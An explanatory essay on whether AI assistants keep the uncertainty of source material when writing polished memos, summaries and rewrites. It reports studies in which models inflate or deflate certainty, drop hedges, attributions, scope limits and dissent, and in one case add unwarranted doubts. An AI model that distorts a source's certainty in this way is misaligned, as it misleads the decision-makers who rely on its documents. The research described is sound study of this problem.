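# Should AI assistants preserve uncertainty when asked to produce polished institutional documents?

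## What a request for a polished document asks for, and what can be lost

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models, which learn from large amounts of text and write replies to what a person types. People use them at work to write institutional documents, meaning the memos, briefings, justifications, case summaries and official records that an organisation issues or keeps and that others rely on. The user normally provides the material (notes, a study, a stack of reports) and asks the assistant for the wording.

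Suppose a council has tried out a telephone system that calls residents back instead of leaving them on hold. An employee's notes contain the line "Callbacks may have reduced complaints at the Ashby office." The employee pastes the notes into an assistant and asks for a professional one-page memo to the director. In the memo, the assistant writes, "The callback system reduces complaints." By most standards of office prose, this sentence is better, but it makes a different claim. The assistant has removed "may have" and the reference to Ashby, and has changed the verb from the past tense to the present. The change of tense is easy to miss, but it turns a report on one trial into a claim about what the system does wherever it is installed. A director deciding whether to buy callbacks for eleven more offices would seem to have much stronger evidence from the memo than from the notes.

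Euronews (2025) reported on a study of ChatGPT use in which writing made up the largest share of work tasks, and most of that writing consisted of changes to the user's own text. Such rewording is the simplest task considered here, since the user expects the meaning to stay the same. A summary requires the assistant to choose what to leave out. When a user wants one briefing from many sources, the assistant has to produce a single account from material that may conflict or vary in quality. When a user wants reasons for a decision already made, any doubt in the material looks like an obstacle.

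### Where doubt sits in a text

The most familiar way to express doubt is with a hedge, a word or phrase such as "may", "suggests" or "probably" that limits commitment to a claim. The employee's notes could express doubt in at least five other ways, and an assistant can lose any one of them while keeping the rest.

| Carrier of doubt | In the notes | In the memo | What the director may now conclude |
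|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "Callbacks may have reduced complaints" | "Callbacks reduced complaints" | Someone established the cause. |
| Attribution (who made the claim) | "The Ashby manager says staff prefer it" | "Staff prefer it" | Someone asked the staff. |
| Numerical range | "A fall of between 5 and 20 percent" | "A fall of 12 percent" | The council could measure the fall precisely. |
| Limit of scope | "At Ashby, from March to May" | Nothing | Other offices would see the same fall, all year. |
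| Recorded dissent | "Finance thinks extra staff explain the fall" | Nothing | Everyone who saw the figures agreed. |
| Note of what nobody checked | "We have not compared Ashby with other offices" | Nothing | Either someone made the comparison or it did not matter. |

The director reasonably infers the conclusions in the last column, though none of them appears in the memo. In *Hedging in discourse*, the philosopher Peter van Elswyk argues that a speaker who utters a plain declarative sentence signals, by default, that they know it to be true. A term like "I think" or "probably" replaces that signal with a weaker one. One test is whether a listener can naturally reply "How do you know?" The question is fair after "The monstera wilted" but odd after "The monstera wilted, I think," because the speaker didn't claim to know. Attribution works the same way. "Theresa thinks the monstera wilted"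 answers the question of which plant wilted without committing the speaker to that answer. If an assistant deletes the hedge, it restores the default, and the employee whose name is on the memo appears to know something that was only tentative in the notes.

Van Elswyk acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether this sort of evidence shows that plain sentences signal knowledge. The dispute matters little for memos, because even if a plain sentence signals only that the writer thinks the claim is likely enough to state, it still signals more confidence than "may have" does.

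According to the same essay, whether a word hedges depends on the question the sentence answers. "The monstera might have wilted" is a hedged answer to "Which plant wilted?" but a direct answer to "Might the monstera have wilted?" Likewise, "may" is not a hedge in "The supplier may default" when that sentence appears in an organisation's list of things that could go wrong. If an editor deletes "may", the entry no longer describes a risk.

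Linguists divide hedges into narrower types. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) separates approximators such as "about" and "somewhat", which loosen the content of a claim, from plausibility shields such as "I think", which lower the speaker's commitment to it. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also counts verbs such as "suggest" and "appear", which leave open whether the claim is true. *Aligning Uncertainty* (Kolagar and Zarcone, 2024) includes two forms that don't look much like hedges. These are conditions, such as "If it rains, we'll stay in", and statements that something was investigated, such as "We examined the role of staffing in complaints". The staffing example reports only that somebody looked, so a summary in which staffing plays a role in complaints adds a finding that isn't in the source.

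Numbers need the same care. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) cites India's 2014 tiger survey, which estimated the population at between 1,945 and 2,491, with a mean of 2,226. A briefing that reports only the mean omits the range that gives readers reason to distrust its last three digits. The paper also quotes Barack Obama's recollection of the advice on whether Osama bin Laden was in the compound that US forces later raided. Some intelligence officers put the chance at 30 or 40 percent, others at 80 or 90, and after hearing them all Obama called it basically 50–50. That may have been a fair working figure for someone who had heard the discussion, but someone reading it in a written record could take it to mean that every officer was equally unsure.

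Van der Bles and colleagues distinguish direct uncertainty, which concerns the claim itself, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the evidence behind it. "Complaints may have fallen" expresses the first kind, and "We have not compared Ashby with other offices" expresses the second. Even careful organizations can have trouble when the two are confused. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category because it judges the evidence of a link to cancer equally strong, but the public can easily take this to mean that they are equally dangerous. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, forbids analysts to put a degree of likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence. Indirect uncertainty is probably easier to lose in a rewrite, since it tends to be stated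 in separate sentences, and removing a whole sentence leaves no visible gap.

### Truth, the model's confidence and the source's confidence

The Ashby sentence raises three separate questions: whether callbacks reduce complaints, how sure the model is that they do, and how sure the author of the notes was. Discussions of AI and uncertainty often treat them as one.

Model uncertainty is the assistant's own doubt about whether something is true. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) quantifies it by sampling a model's answers repeatedly and estimating how likely they are to conflict. The aim is for the model's wording to match its confidence, so that a model whose answers keep changing also sounds unsure. This is sensible when the model answers a question from what it learned in training, but it is little help with the memo, because the model has no knowledge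 of the Ashby office beyond the notes. It may well have learned a lot about callback systems in general, but confidence based on that knowledge doesn't belong in a sentence about what this council found.

Source uncertainty is the doubt, limits, disagreement or attribution present in the material the user supplied. Belem and colleagues give a compact way to think about whether it survives. Let c(x) be the expressed certainty of a text x, meaning how sure the text makes its claim sound, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a source text x_o and the model's version x_M, the change is

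δ = c(x_M) − c(x_o).

If δ is zero, the rewrite preserved the source's certainty. A positive δ is inflation and a negative δ is deflation. Either is certainty distortion if the user wanted the meaning kept. If the source's "may have reduced" scores 0.4 and the rewrite's "reduces" scores 0.95, δ is 0.55. A later trial proving that callbacks work everywhere wouldn't change δ, because the formula doesn't include whether the claim is true or what the model thinks of it.

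This applies even when the source is wrong. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a study of how models summarise documents, sometimes deliberately uses a document whose central claim is false. Under its scoring instructions, a summary counts as "faithful" only if it keeps both the meaning and the strength of that claim, so if the document says "proved", the summary should be equally committed. This standard is reasonable, even though it rewards repeating a falsehood, because a summary reports what a document contains, and readers need to know how strongly the author put the point in order to judge the document. An assistant that spots the error can flag it separately, in its own voice. If it writes "may" in the summary instead, readers will mistake the assistant's doubt for the author's.

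The same instructions allow a summary to omit peripheral details, such as the number of researchers and the methodology. That is reasonable for grading news-style summaries, but it would be a risky rule for institutional documents, where the methodology might be an informal survey of four people.

A rewrite can contain no false facts and still mislead, because a claim's truth is separate from the source's uncertainty about it. Suppose callbacks really do reduce complaints. A fact-checker with perfect knowledge would pass the memo, but the director would still believe that the council had evidence it lacks. *Words of Estimative Probability*, by the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent, describes an officer briefing a commander at a map. The officer first reports a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which a reconnaissance camera photographed. The officer then says that it is "almost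 certainly" a military airfield, judging from the aircraft parked there and the look of the support buildings. Kent reckoned that this evidence went about 90 percent of the way to establishing the claim. Finally, the officer says it is possible that the country will lengthen the runway, for which there is almost no evidence. If a rewrite cut "almost certainly", the officer's statement would usually still turn out true, but the commander could no longer tell what the camera recorded from what the officer inferred, and would have less reason to order a second flight.

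### Hedges that deserve to go

Many hedges add no information, and good editors remove them. In *Why Academics Stink at Writing*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2014) complains of prose padded with "somewhat", "to a certain degree" and "I would argue", which writers use to protect themselves from critics. One example is a letter of recommendation for a student able to educate herself in "virtually any area" that interests her. Pinker asks which areas the writer meant to exclude. Presumably there were none, so the reader loses no information if "virtually" is removed.

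Pinker told the journalist Jesse Singal that hedging differs from qualifying, which means stating where a generalisation holds and where it does not. Pinker called it "mandatory" to set out a study's limits and the contrary evidence, and considers it even better to state plainly how large an effect is and how certain. "Complaints at Ashby fell by between 5 and 20 percent" avoids "may" and gives the director more information than "may have reduced" does.

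But the same word can be padding in one document and evidence in another. In a personnel file, "allegedly" may be the only thing separating what a colleague claimed from what an investigator found, and without it the file records the misconduct as fact. Pinker, in the interview with Singal, also dismissed the crime reporter's "allegedly" as pure self-defence, which is too quick for institutional documents. Checking whether a hedge reflects something in the source is a better test than any list of bad words. "May have" in the Ashby notes reflects the missing comparison and the finance team's rival explanation, while "virtually" in the letter has no such basis. An assistant has to return to the source to apply this test, because the sentence alone often won't show which kind of hedge it contains.

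Readers may misunderstand even an informative hedge. In 1951 Kent and other members of the Board of National Estimates, which prepared assessments for senior US officials, agreed on a text that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but the head of the State Department's planning staff took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the other members what they had meant, their answers ranged from odds of 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20. Preserving a source's uncertainty therefore sometimes requires replacing a hedge word with something clearer.

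### What the user wants and what the readers need

The employee has good reasons to ask for firm, short prose. A director with thirty memos to read wants the point in the first line. Readers who see "possible" on every page stop noticing it, and Kent worried that they would then miss the one possibility worth planning for. Some sentences in a memo should have no hedge at all. "The council will extend the trial to two more offices" announces a decision, and a hedge would confuse readers about whether it had been made.

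Findings can legitimately be stated firmly too. The European Food Safety Authority advises governments on risks in food, and officials often press it for a plain "safe" or "not safe". *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* allows an unqualified answer if someone has defined the level of certainty that "safe" requires. Readers can then check the definition to see how much doubt "safe" allows. ODNI likewise wants a clear main message up front and tells analysts not to avoid hard judgments for fear of being wrong. It also requires them to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainties and point out significant differences of judgment.

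Readers have an interest in knowing how strong the evidence is because they will rely on it to spend money, treat a patient or close a case. The *Evidence Communication Rules for Policy (ECR-P) critical appraisal tool*, a checklist for research meant to inform policy, therefore checks whether the authors state what they do not know and how good their evidence is. When the user has not mentioned the source's doubt or has asked for its removal, how much of it an assistant should keep depends partly on what the assistant owes to each of these people. The request rarely settles this. An employee who asks for a professional tone may want the padding removed, may want the trial to sound like a success, or may be thinking only about spelling and the order of the paragraphs. The director, who has to act on the memo, sees neither the request nor the notes.

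## How rewording a sentence changes how certain it sounds

Even rewording, the simplest of these tasks, often changes how certain a claim sounds. When Belem and colleagues had five language models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers, between 37.5 and 64 percent of the paraphrases sounded more certain or less certain than the originals. Most of the models tended towards greater certainty. How worrying this is depends on what counts as a change and how well changes can be detected.

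### Counting the changes

The difference δ, a rewrite's expressed certainty minus the source's, describes one pair of texts. To describe a model's habits, Belem and colleagues take a set D of n pairs and work out the share in which δ is not zero:

CD(D) = (number of pairs in D with δ ≠ 0) ÷ n.

CD stands for certainty distortion. Inflation and deflation are also reported separately, each as a share of all pairs. Suppose an assistant rewords five sentences about the Ashby trial, each with a known certainty score.

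| Source | Rewrite | c(source) | c(rewrite) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Callbacks may have reduced complaints" | "Callbacks reduced complaints" | 0.40 | 0.90 | +0.50 |
| "Staff seem to prefer callbacks" | "Staff appear to prefer callbacks" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| "The line was down for two days" | "The line was out of service for two days" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| "The new rota probably shortened waits" | "The new rota shortened waits" | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.20 |
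| "Waits fell every month" | "Waits appear to have fallen every month" | 0.95 | 0.65 | −0.30 |

Three of the five differences are not zero, so CD is 3 ÷ 5, or 60 percent. Inflation affected two sentences (40 percent) and deflation affected one (20 percent), a ratio of 2. The average δ is only 0.08, because the deflated sentence cancels part of the inflation and the two unchanged sentences bring the average closer to zero. Someone who looked only at the average would think the assistant had done fairly well. CD counts all three changes, but it gives the lost "probably" in the fourth row the same weight as the lost "may have" in the first, so a CD of 60 percent doesn't mean that 60 percent of the sentences changed enough to mislead anyone.

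### Judging which sentence sounds surer

To score the certainty of real sentences, Belem and colleagues first tried classifiers, small models trained to rate one sentence at a time. Their scores fell when a sentence became less confident but barely rose when it became more confident. One classifier gave 0.997 out of 1 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something, and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it.

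The researchers therefore used a model judge, a language model that compares texts in place of human raters. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini received each original and its rewrite as Text A and Text B, without any indication of which was the original. It had to reason about the wording, then choose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B". Model judges can favour a text because of its position, so the judge compared every pair twice, in opposite orders. If both verdicts picked the same text but differed in strength, the researchers kept the weaker one. If the verdicts contradicted each other, they counted the pair as a tie. This happened for 7 to 18 percent of the scientific sentences, depending on the model and task.

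To check the judge, the researchers asked people to compare 240 of the pairs, and kept the answers of 129 people after quality checks. These people often disagreed, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A person's ratings typically had a correlation of 0.34 with the average of everyone else's, while the judge's had a correlation of 0.47. The judge therefore tracks the general view better than an average person does, which is good enough for estimating rates over hundreds of sentences but is weak support for any single verdict.

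The judge also finds differences where there may be none. In an early trial with a simpler prompt, it compared 100 pairs that the researchers had written to be equally certain, and it called nine of the rewrites more certain and four less certain. People also had trouble agreeing on such pairs, so some of those 13 verdicts may have been right. But if the final judge errs at a similar rate, a measured distortion rate of 12 percent could be mostly noise, while a rate of 75 percent could not.

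Judges can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a real change. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, made one change in each of 80 passages, such as replacing "roughly" with "exactly", and asked four model judges whether the meaning was the same. When another model had also reworded the surrounding prose, the judges wrongly approved the same change 23 to 60 percentage points more often. Adding a short checklist of things to compare, including certainty and frequency, removed much of the problem. The judge in the sentence study had a similar advantage because its instructions asked only about confidence.

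### How often each model changed the certainty

Belem and colleagues used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of which they chose for their uncertain language. The models either paraphrased a scientific sentence or rewrote it as a New York Times journalist would. They either paraphrased a radiology sentence or simplified it for a patient. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that sounded either more certain or less certain than the original.

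| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

News rewriting produced the highest rate of changes in certainty for every model. One source sentence said that studies "provide evidence" that growth factors could help a wound regenerate. GPT-5.4 nano kept that phrase, while Claude Haiku wrote "Scientists have discovered". The radiology changes could be just as consequential. One rewrite changed "appears top normal in size", which means the heart is at the upper end of the normal range, to "The heart is a normal size."

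The researchers suggest that radiology rates were lower because a model has no knowledge of a particular patient's chest, whereas a general scientific claim may resemble firmer statements in its training data. The prompts could also explain the difference, because models were instructed to avoid copying phrases from the source when paraphrasing scientific text but had no such instruction for radiology text. A model that can't reuse "may be" has to find a substitute, which will often be a little stronger or weaker. An employee who asks for a light polish doesn't impose this rule, so the science figures may overstate what happens to an ordinary memo. The simplification prompt, which gave the lowest rates for most models, included instructions to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations.

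Claude Haiku, Gemini and Qwen inflated certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they deflated it, in both science and radiology. GPT-5.4 nano was roughly balanced on science, but on radiology it inflated certainty three times as often as it deflated it. Llama was balanced on science, but on radiology it deflated certainty more often than it inflated it.

Any such imbalance could arise partly because a very tentative sentence can hardly become more tentative. The researchers therefore compared the least certain quarter of the scientific sentences with the most certain quarter. If the models were only moving sentences towards a middling level of certainty, they should have weakened the confident ones about as often as they strengthened the tentative ones. Four of the five strengthened 50 to 75 percent of the tentative sentences, while the models weakened only 20 to 50 percent of the confident ones.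 Claude Haiku and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the sentences that were already confident. In one of these, three in four participants "perceived" that alcohol advertisements broke an industry code. In Claude Haiku's version, the advertisements were "identified" as violations, which turns the participants' opinion into a fact about the advertisements.

Most of the shifts were small. When the researchers counted only rewrites judged "clearly" more or less certain, the rates for news rewriting fell to between 4.3 and 15.6 percent, though four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Someone reading a single sentence might not notice the smaller shifts. But if 5 percent of the sentences in a forty-sentence report changed clearly, two of its claims would be stated with the wrong degree of certainty, and readers couldn't tell which two from the report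 alone.

Human writers change certainty too. The same judge found a shift in 23.9 percent of human-written news sentences about the same findings, compared with 44.3 to 75.3 percent for the models. This comparison is not controlled, because nobody asked the journalists to rewrite a given sentence. They may have read the whole paper or interviewed its authors, which could have justified a firmer or softer statement. The researchers had also picked findings whose news versions closely matched them in content, which may have made the journalists look more faithful than usual. A fair test would give people and models the same sentences and instructions.

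Institutional documents are longer than a sentence, so Belem and colleagues also had the models paraphrase and summarise 500 academic abstracts, and paraphrase and simplify the findings sections of 800 radiology reports. The judge matched each claim to its counterpart before comparing their certainty. Certainty changed in 15.0 to 24.8 percent of the matched claims from abstracts, and increases were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as decreases. For radiology reports, certainty changed in only 2 to 5 percent of matched claims. These results are less secure than the sentence-level ones because the researchers didn't check the document judge against human ratings. The results also exclude claims that were dropped entirely, which may be the larger loss in a summary.

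Clinicians who correct AI drafts tend to add doubt more often than they remove it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared 62,811 sections of draft notes, which commercial software had produced from recorded consultations, with the clinicians' final versions. Clinicians replaced unhedged wording with hedged wording in 4,803 sections, and hedged wording with unhedged wording in 3,135. Their most frequent swap was "possibly" for "likely". The drafts may well have sounded too sure, though clinicians may also have added doubts that nobody voiced during the consultation, or hedged to protect themselves legally.

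### Larger models and repeated rewriting

The five models in the main experiment were mostly small or cheap, so Belem and colleagues also tested larger models from the same families on news rewriting and radiology paraphrases. In news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 distorted 55.7 percent of sentences, compared with 74.8 percent for Claude Haiku. Gemini 3.5 Flash distorted 69.5 percent, slightly less than the smaller Gemini's 75.3 percent. The full-size GPT-5.4 did no better than the nano version, at 46.1 percent against 44.3 percent.

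In news sentences, however, GPT-5.4 unexpectedly made 31 percent sound less certain and only 15.1 percent sound more certain. In radiology paraphrases, it made 16.2 percent sound more certain and less than 3 percent sound less certain. A company that picked GPT-5.4 for its caution in one kind of document could find it overconfident in another.

A language model normally picks each next word with some randomness from among the likely ones. When the researchers made the models always pick the most likely word, distortion rose by 9 to 20 percent, and most of the additional changes were inflation. Random variation therefore doesn't explain the distortion, and firmer phrasing is apparently the most probable output for these models.

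Documents in an organisation usually pass through an assistant more than once. An employee may polish the notes before a manager tightens the memo and a communications team reworks it for the board. To imitate this, the researchers had each model paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase its own output until it had five versions, and compared each version with the original. Nearly all the distortion in scientific sentences came with the first rewrite, but inflation kept growing in radiology sentences. Claude Haiku had inflated 20 percent of the radiology sentences after one rewrite and 40 percent after five, while deflation stayed roughly flat.

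One radiology sentence began as "There could be tiny pleural effusions", meaning small amounts of fluid around the lungs. In later versions the effusions "may be present", and then they "are present". A reviewer comparing the first two versions would probably see nothing wrong, since "could be" and "may be" are close to synonyms. The final change also looks small unless the reviewer checks the original. The model making that change can't check it, because it has only the latest version. This may explain why radiology sentences that had become more certain rarely returned to their original level of certainty. The radiology sources also contained about three times as many uncertain expressions per hundred words as the scientific ones, which gave the models more of them to remove, though the researchers present this only as a possible contributor.

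### Asking the model to keep the certainty

Telling the assistant not to do this helps, but only partly. Belem and colleagues added three short instructions to the science prompts, one at a time: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate (make things up), and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent for paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent for news rewriting.

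The first two instructions reduced errors in both directions, but paraphrases were still inflated more often than deflated. Only the instruction about certainty removed this bias, leaving about 19 percent of the paraphrases inflated and 21 percent deflated. This balance helps someone averaging over thousands of sentences. It does little for the director reading about Ashby, because a memo that overstates the effect on complaints and understates the effect on waiting times is wrong about both.

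Stricter editing rules may reduce overstatement without eliminating it. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a preliminary test on invented research paragraphs, in which a plain request to "polish" led two models, one of them the older GPT-4o mini, to strengthen claims in all 45 cases. Rules that tied the revision to the supplied evidence stopped the models from adding promotional words such as "dramatically", but the models still removed hedges, and claims drifted in 60 to 63 percent of cases. The scoring mostly counted words, so it couldn't distinguish hedges that expressed real doubt from padding. The pattern is still plausible, because it is easier to avoid adding words than to notice when deleting one changes a claim.

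### What might cause the changes

A model that shortens a sentence may drop a hedge to save words. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain than the source. But news rewriting still inflated certainty more than paraphrasing did after they controlled for length and change in meaning. A model can also inflate certainty without shortening the sentence, for example by replacing "suggest" with "prove". For several models, roughly half of the news rewrites within one word of the source's length still sounded more certain.

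Models don't seem to strengthen the claims they believe or weaken those they doubt. The researchers asked the models how far they agreed with each scientific claim and compared the answers with how the rewrites changed the claim's certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, which is close to zero and slightly in the opposite direction from what that pattern would produce. Training a model to be more accurate about what it knows may therefore do little for its rewrites.

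The experiments didn't directly test either of two possible explanations for the added certainty. Models may have learned the habits of each genre, such as the confident tone of science journalism, and apply them regardless of the source. That would explain the "Scientists have discovered" sentences better than the added certainty in plain paraphrases. Preference training, which rewards the kinds of answers that raters choose, may also favour decisive prose.

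### Grammar corrections and neutral essays

A cautious user might ask for grammar corrections only. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested this request in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, using 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay by hand after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, with instructions that ranged from a general revision to minimal edits or grammar corrections alone.

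The researchers compared the drafts using embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar content lie close together. The students' own revisions moved their essays slightly, in varied directions. The models moved the essays further, all in much the same direction, even when told to make minimal edits.

One student wrote that the "perks" did not outweigh the "cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku removed "perhaps", which made the student's tentative conclusion firm. It also reversed the comparison to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America is not ready, so the argument no longer makes sense.

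In another essay, the student reported the arguments for and against self-driving cars made by supporters and opponents before concluding in favour of them. In its general revision, GPT-5 mini wrote that "a careful assessment shows" the benefits outweigh the risks. This removed the attribution and presented as evidence an assessment that the student had neither carried out nor mentioned.

These examples are more informative than the embedding results, because embeddings reflect changes in vocabulary and style as well as meaning and don't measure certainty separately. The models given the grammar instruction also received the expert's comments, some of which concerned the argument itself. A user who pastes in a draft without comments might get a lighter edit.

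Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five worked alone, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of the second group avoided the assistant or used it mainly for information and advice, while the rest had it generate much of the text. The proportion of essays that took no side was 68.9 percent higher among these heavy users than among people working alone. This increase is relative, so if 30 percent of the unassisted essays had been neutral, about 51 percent of the heavily assisted ones would have been.

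This is consistent with the finding that assistants make text more confident, because a sentence can sound certain without taking a side. "Money and happiness have a complex relationship," for example, contains no hedge and takes no side. Similarly, an assistant can remove the doubt from each sentence of a memo without saying whether the council should buy the callback system, leaving the director without the judgment the employee was asked for.

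The happiness experiment is also weaker evidence about what assistants cause than its random assignment suggests, because the researchers randomized access to the assistant but people chose how much to use it. Those who had no strong opinion about money may have been the ones who let the model write. Heavy users said their essays sounded less like them, but they were about as satisfied with the results as people who had worked alone, which makes them unlikely to go back and check.

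### Newer models that add doubt

Belem and colleagues produced their rewrites between March and May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), Liao, Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, on 77 paragraphs from computer science papers. When asked for a revision that would hold up under peer review, recent GPT models weakened the papers' claims. GPT-6 Astra softened 38 percent of the claims and retracted another 7.9 percent, writing that they did not hold or had not been shown. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12 percent and retracted 0.4 percent.

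The wording of the request strongly affected whether the models added doubts that the source didn't contain. None of the same 12 models did so when the researchers asked them only to "polish this paragraph", but added doubts returned when the request called for scientific accuracy, even with no mention of review. Counting added doubts doesn't measure how often a model removes a "may", so this result doesn't show that newer models have stopped inflating claims when they polish. Still, certainty can move in either direction depending on what the user asks for. An employee who wants a memo to "stand up to scrutiny" may get a different version of the evidence from one who wants it to "read well".

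Some of the added caution was justified. GPT-6 Astra's rewrites were most cautious when it was asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Two doctoral students checked 58 claims from these rewrites against the full papers. They agreed that the model had changed 48 of the claims, and that 28 of the changes were warranted and 10 unnecessary. They also examined 60 qualifications that three models had added in response to the same request, and both considered 36 redundant, often because the authors had already limited the claim.

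One of the unnecessary changes was to a paragraph about summaries of scientific articles. The authors had concluded that one journal's summaries simplified the originals more than another's, and readability scores elsewhere in their paper confirmed it. GPT-6 Astra replaced this conclusion with "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". It had received only that paragraph, so it hadn't seen the scores, and its wording implied that the authors had no evidence beyond authorship and length.

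## How summaries and research reports drop limits and disagreement

Unlike a rewording, a summary has to leave out most of the claims in the text. The change in a claim's expressed certainty, δ, can't be measured for a claim that the assistant drops. A summary that drops limits and disagreement can therefore mislead readers by making the evidence seem much stronger, even if every claim it keeps is exactly as certain as in the original.

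### What a length limit removes

Suppose the callback trial at Ashby has produced a twelve-page evaluation, and the director asks for it in two sentences. The evaluation makes six main points:

- Monthly complaints fell from 60 before the trial to 51 by its end.
- In the year before the trial, monthly complaints ranged from 48 to 66.
- Two extra staff joined the phone team when the trial began.
- Callers who received a callback rated the service 4.2 out of 5.
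- Only 31 of the 400 callers surveyed replied.
- Callers over 70 missed about a third of their callbacks.

An assistant looking for the points that best answer "Did callbacks work?" will probably keep the fall in complaints and the high rating. The earlier range, the extra staff and the response rate look like background because they don't answer the question themselves, but the director needs them to judge how far to trust the answers.

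The assistant then shortens what it has kept. It cuts "fell from 60 to 51" to "fell", so the director can't see the size of the drop or notice that 51 complaints would have been ordinary for a month the year before. The summary reads, "Complaints fell during the callback trial at Ashby. Callers rated the new service 4.2 out of 5." Both sentences are accurate, but together they suggest a success that the evaluation doesn't establish. The director will probably assume that callbacks caused the fall, though the summary doesn't state this.

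Lack of space is only part of the problem. The assistant could have used its two sentences to write, "Complaints fell from 60 to 51 a month, within the normal range, after Ashby introduced callbacks and added two staff. Callers rated callbacks highly, but only 31 of 400 replied." This version still omits the callbacks that older people missed, which may matter more to the council than the ratings do.

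Giving a model a list of things to keep can change what it selects. In *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline*, researchers gave GPT-4o the text of surgical trials and had it rewrite their abstracts under tight constraints. The new abstracts were more complete on all 14 items of a reporting checklist, including harms and the method of randomisation, which the original abstracts had often left out. When *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) tied models' health summaries to evidence in the patient's record, the summaries matched the record's certainty more closely but became harder to read and used more medical terms. That test used partly synthetic records and automatic scoring, so it is only rough evidence of how much readability a hospital would lose.

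### Findings that become broader

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often summaries drop limits on scope. They collected 4,900 summaries, written by ten models, of texts from leading journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. Of these, 4,300 summarized abstracts and 600 summarized full medical articles. Coders checked each original and summary for three kinds of broad conclusion.

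| Kind of broad conclusion | Original | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Generic statement, about a whole category with no quantity | Patients on aspirin had more blood clots after hip or knee surgery than patients on enoxaparin | Enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after such surgery |
| Present tense | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them |
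| Advice | Results "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" | The diet "should be considered" |

Generic statements don't specify how many cases they cover. "Children like sweets" could mean some, most or all children. The researchers counted each kind of change separately for the older models, and the most common was replacing a quantified claim with a generic one.

Some originals already had broad conclusions, so the researchers compared how many originals and how many summaries had them. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. The next table shows how many summaries had one, for the six models that received all three prompts. One prompt asked only for a summary, one told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and one told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

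| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Subtracting the 20 originals gives the study's best-known result, that models overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases. That range covers only ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek, and only medical abstracts. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the originals. Utrecht University's announcement, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, omits some of these limits. It refers to "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73 percent of cases, although Peters and Chin-Yee compared only how broad the claims were and did not assess whether the evidence supported them.

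The researchers also compared the models' summaries of the full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. The expert summaries were about as restrained as the articles. The paper describes the models' summaries as nearly five times more likely to contain broad conclusions, but this figure is an odds ratio (4.85), not a ratio of probabilities. If 30 percent of the human summaries had broad conclusions, this odds ratio would mean that about 68 percent of the models' summaries did, or a little over twice as many. The human writers were also specialists addressing other specialists, and a university press office might have drawn broad conclusions more often.

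Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with the plain request, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. The researchers speculate that the instruction may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. A simpler possibility is that "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" doesn't mention scope, so a model can follow it and still write a broad sentence that sounds true. That would fit the paraphrasing experiments by Belem and colleagues, in which the bias towards greater certainty disappeared only when the instruction mentioned certainty.

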